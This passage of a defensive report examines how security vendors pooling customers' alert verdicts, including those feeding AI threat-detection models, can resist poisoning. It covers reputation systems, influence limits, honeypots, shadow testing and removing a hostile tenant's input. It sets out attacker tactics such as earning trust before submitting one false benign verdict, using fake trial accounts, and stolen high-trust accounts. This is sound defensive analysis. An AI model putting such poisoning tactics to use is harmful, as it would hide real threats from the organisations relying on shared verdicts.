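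In a simulation where 15% of users were malicious and reported correctly only 30% of the time, these strict settings kept essentially all the malicious users out of the trusted group, but also kept out 22% of the honest users. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, all the honest users got in, but 14% of the trusted group was malicious. When attackers always reported correctly, they joined the trusted group even under the strict settings, although they made up less than 20% of it.

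An attacker can also build a good record by correctly reporting its own attacks. Zheleva and colleagues point out that a spammer can always be the first to report their own spam, so they suggest rewarding a few early reporters chosen at random. Likewise, the criminal group could release a program it no longer needed, be the first to grade it malicious, and collect the reward.

In tests on real reports, when one trusted report was enough to block a message, about 35,000 trusted users caught 44% of the spam that had got past the provider's existing filter. The share dropped significantly when the system required more than one trusted report, because few people report spam on any given day. Zheleva and colleagues conclude that a system like this needs a large trusted group.

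Cloudmark's penalties depend on people noticing mistakes, such as when unblocked spam reaches their inboxes. Nobody sees a suppressed alert, so a security vendor that copied the system would penalize customers much more reliably for raising false alarms than for hiding real threats.

It would also cost the hospital trust for being the first to be right, at least until the trusted majority changed its mind.

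### The Influence Limiter

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposes a method for recommender systems in which a rater gains influence only by having made earlier predictions more accurate, not by having agreed with others. Resnick and Sami summarise the method in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

Applied to security, the service would predict the hospital's verdict on each new alert as a number from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). The prediction's error is the square of its distance from the verdict the hospital eventually gives. Every other tenant has a balance, which changes each time the hospital grades an alert that the tenant has also judged:

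starting balance = c ÷ n

new balance = old balance + (error before the tenant's verdict − error after it)

Here n is the number of fake accounts that the vendor wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will accept from all of them together. Turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one does damage of 1. A tenant's next verdict may never do more damage than the tenant's current balance. The vendor can enforce this by moving the prediction only part of the way towards the tenant's verdict. If the balance is 0.01, the prediction moves 1% of the way, and once the balance reaches 1, it moves the whole way.

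Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so a new tenant starts with a balance of 0.01. The service predicts 0.5 for an alert, and the tenant's verdict of malicious moves the prediction to 0.505. If the hospital later confirms the threat, the error has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.245, and the tenant's balance rises to about 0.015. If the alert is benign, the balance falls to about 0.005.

A tenant that was right about 13 such alerts in a row would have full influence. But if the service had already predicted 0.9 each time, the tenant would need more than 250 correct verdicts. Giving little credit for predictable verdicts corrects the flaw in PhishTank's record-keeping, where anyone could build a good reputation by voting "phishing" on obvious cases.

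Because a balance can't fall below zero, the harm a tenant causes can exceed its earlier improvements by at most c ÷ n, so n fake accounts can do at most c of net damage. In the worked case, the 15 trial tenants could do at most 0.15 between them. Unlike the robust averages used in federated learning, this guarantee doesn't require most participants to be honest. Resnick and Sami also show that a tenant gains the most influence by rating honestly.

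A criminal group could still build a good record first, but it would have to help the hospital as much as it later hurt it. However, the method treats all errors as equal. After 13 correct verdicts on minor alerts, an attacker could submit one completely wrong verdict on the program it cares about, which might harm the hospital far more than the correct verdicts helped. Resnick and Sami contrast their method with a voting system that limits each participant's effect on any single outcome. A vendor could use both limits, so that even a tenant with a large balance couldn't decide a verdict alone.

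The method's other weaknesses are more specific to security:

- It needs the hospital to grade the alert eventually. If a false verdict suppresses the alert, the attacker's balance never falls.
- It measures only the immediate effect of a verdict. If other customers copy the attacker's verdict, the method doesn't charge the attacker for the damage that their copies do. Resnick and Sami list this as a problem for future work.
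- It can't withstand an unlimited number of accounts. Resnick and Sami (2008) prove that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with log(n ÷ c). With c at 1, withstanding 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles this amount. Withstanding unlimited accounts would mean ignoring everyone.

The proof relies on the fact that a knowledgeable newcomer looks like a lucky guesser until it has rated many items. Researchers have since looked for similar guarantees in other settings. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do when people are deciding whether to deal with one another.

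### Does earned influence favour large customers?

Customers with more alerts earn influence faster. Organisations using Microsoft's threat-detection agent gave an average of about five grades in 120 days. At that rate, an organisation would need about ten months to give 13 grades, even if every grade were correct and every alert were uncertain. The ten most active organisations would need about two months. Small customers may never earn much influence, although a small clinic could be the first to encounter a threat aimed at clinics.

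Capping each customer's influence reduces this advantage. Under the Influence Limiter, a bank with 10,000 correct verdicts can't move a prediction further than a clinic whose balance has reached 1, though the bank can judge far more alerts. A vendor could also check a new customer's identity and then give it a higher starting balance, but this would help a group like Nitrogen, which buys licences in real companies' names.

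Reducing the influence of heavy contributors also has a drawback. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, studied Web of Trust, a service where users rate websites. A small share of users contributed most of the ratings, as on PhishTank, but the service identified bad sites more comprehensively than three automated services.

### Checking verdicts against something trustworthy

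A vendor can check customers' reports against evidence the customers don't control. CrowdSec runs honeypots, decoy servers that exist only to attract attacks. If a user reports an address and a honeypot later reports it for the same kind of attack, the user's trust score goes up. CrowdSec also weights reports by the type of attack. It keeps all reports from detection rules it fully trusts, half or a quarter of those from less certain rules, and none from the weakest.

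Honeypots provide a record only for common threats, since CrowdSec says they detect only blind, internet-wide scanning. A customer's score could therefore reflect how well it recognises crude attacks, even though the shared verdict that matters concerns a targeted one. To improve its score, an attacker could also scan the internet from its own address and report that address before the honeypots did.

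When other users report a CrowdSec user's address, CrowdSec lowers that user's score, which makes it harder to poison the pool with hacked machines. But an attacker might be able to lower an honest user's score by reporting that user's address. How easily an attacker could do this depends on whose reports count, which CrowdSec doesn't explain.

For files, a sandbox and the vendor's own analysts are better sources of truth. The 360 verdicts in the worked case all concern one program, so one thorough analysis would settle most of them. The vendor could reserve such analysis for programs whose shared verdict is about to change, especially to benign.

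Neither source helps with alerts whose correct verdict depends on whether the activity was permitted, such as the one about the contractor's visit. That is a good reason not to let verdicts on those alerts affect other customers at all.

### Different rules for "malicious" and "benign"

Attackers who want to hide a threat need other customers to accept a benign verdict. A vendor can apply stricter rules to benign verdicts than to malicious ones, which makes this harder without slowing down warnings.

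The system that Zheleva and colleagues tested limits customers' influence the most, because only reports of spam affect what it blocks. A report of "not spam" can lower the reporter's trust if the community disagrees, but it never unblocks anything. Malicious users who join the trusted group can therefore do harm only by withholding reports, which makes the system less useful but leaves the provider's ordinary filter intact. CrowdSec's pool works similarly. Its software reports attacks, and addresses drop off the list when the reports stop.

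Security vendors would lose more by ignoring benign verdicts. Since about four in five of the grades in Microsoft's sample were harmless ones, a pool of malicious verdicts alone would discard most of the feedback. A compromise would tie the evidence the vendor requires to the harm a wrong verdict could do:

| Proposed effect on other customers | Evidence the vendor might require |
|---|---|
| Show that one customer considers a program malicious | One established tenant |
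| Block the program everywhere | Several independent tenants, or the vendor's own analysis |
| Show that some customers consider it harmless | Several independent tenants, with the number displayed |
| Lower an alert's priority or close it | The vendor's own analysis, however many customers agree |

Under these rules, the hospital's first warning would reach other analysts at once, but one hostile customer couldn't get its rival's bookkeeping software blocked. Applying the last row would take up the vendor's analysts' time, and customers would keep seeing some false alarms until the vendor investigated them.

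### Testing a change before it takes effect

CrowdSec can run a new rule in "shadow mode", where it evaluates addresses without affecting the blocklist. In recurring meetings, its staff check addresses that the system has accepted or rejected against their own judgement. A vendor could treat customers' feedback in the same way by computing what the shared results would be with the latest verdicts included, and examining the differences before releasing the new results.

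CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules to a small group first, but a gradual release is bad at revealing missed threats. A shadow test can do better because it compares two versions on the same alerts. Suppose the updated model would close 400 alerts a day that the current one leaves open, and four of them are real attacks that it misclassifies because of false verdicts. If analysts check 50 of the 400 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 200 raises this to 94%. They could reach 94% with fewer checks by starting with types of alert that few tenants have graded.

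The vendor could also recalculate each result with one tenant left out at a time, and hold back any result that changes. This would catch the stolen account in the hospital example, because removing it lowers the benign share from 50% to zero. It would miss the 15 trial tenants. With every verdict counted, removing one of them only lowers the share from 87.5% to 86.8%, while removing all 15 lowers it to 25%. So the vendor would also have to leave out groups of tenants that look related.

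Holding malicious verdicts back for a day would delay warnings about short-lived malware. Delaying benign verdicts matters much less, because a customer who waits a day for a false alarm to clear loses some time but isn't exposed to an attack. A vendor could therefore release malicious verdicts quickly and keep benign ones in shadow mode for longer.

### Removing one customer's input

When a vendor discovers a hostile account, it needs a provenance record for every verdict to trace what the account contributed. The record should show which tenant and user gave the verdict, when, and which shared results used it. A private code would be enough to identify each tenant.

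How easily a vendor can remove a hostile customer's verdicts depends on how the service uses them. A service that counts past verdicts can delete that customer's and recalculate almost at once. One that retrains every week from stored grades, as Guided Response does, could leave them out of the next run. A large model trained once on years of data is much harder to correct.

The vendor could limit each customer's influence by dividing its customers into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each group's verdicts and taking a majority vote. One hostile customer could then influence only one vote in 20, and removing its verdicts would mean retraining only one small model. However, each model would be worse at recognising rare threats because it would learn from only a twentieth of the customers, and recognising those threats is much of the reason for pooling.

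CrowdSec says that after an attempt to poison its data, it can replay its expert system, the software that decides which addresses to list, with different rules. It doesn't say whether it can also replay past decisions without a particular contributor. According to CrowdSec's *Community Blocklist*, a report counts only if it comes from an official detection rule that the user hasn't modified. The company verifies this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the rule with that of its own copy. The check stops a user from inventing a rule that reports innocent addresses, but not from feeding false log entries to an official rule.

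In June 2026 Microsoft published five principles for AI memory, the information that an assistant keeps between conversations:

1. Store a memory only if it reflects what the user intended, and record where it came from.
2. Enforce access limits with ordinary software, because instructions to the model are not a reliable barrier.
3. Check a stored memory again for relevance, age and tampering before using it.
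4. Give security teams a record of what changed, when, why and from what source.
5. Let users review, edit and delete memories.

Most of these principles would suit pooled verdicts well. Under the third, for example, a vendor would re-examine a two-year-old benign verdict before letting it close an alert today. But Microsoft wrote them for memory in products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and doesn't apply them to verdicts shared between tenants. Even in Copilot, which logs when a memory changes, tracing how that memory affected later answers is still a goal.

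After removing a hostile tenant's input, the vendor would also have to find the customers that input had affected. This is much easier if the vendor has recorded which alerts the shared result closed or downgraded.

### What vendors have disclosed

Services that pool spam reports and attacking addresses have published the most detailed descriptions of these controls. Vendors of AI security assistants have published much less about how they weigh customers' verdicts. In the table, "not disclosed" means that the material in this section and earlier ones doesn't include the answer.

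| Service | Minimum number of contributors | Weight based on record | Independent check | Way to remove one contributor's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudmark | Several trusted users | Yes | Later reports from trusted users | Not disclosed |
| CrowdSec | 50 or more, depending on the attack | Yes, with at least six months of accurate reports | Honeypots and staff review | Not disclosed; it can replay decisions with different rules |
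| PhishTank | Several voters | Yes, according to its developers | Moderators | Not disclosed |
| WildFire | None needed | Not applicable, because Palo Alto Networks decides | Sandbox, with staff review of disputes | Staff can correct a verdict |
| Guided Response | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though the model can learn each organisation's habits | Test set made of customers' own grades | Not disclosed |
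| Community Verdict | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Includes SentinelOne's own experts, but their role is unclear | Not disclosed |

In an undated FAQ, CrowdSec said that users with the highest trust rank could publish an address without anyone else confirming it. The company's current description doesn't mention this exception, but if it still applies, one stolen account with that rank could bypass the 50-contributor minimum.

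Vendors have good reason to keep their exact weights and thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below the limits. But they could still publish the most that one tenant can change, like the maximum of c that Resnick and Sami's method guarantees. Customers would then know how exposed they are, and attackers wouldn't learn how to reach that maximum.
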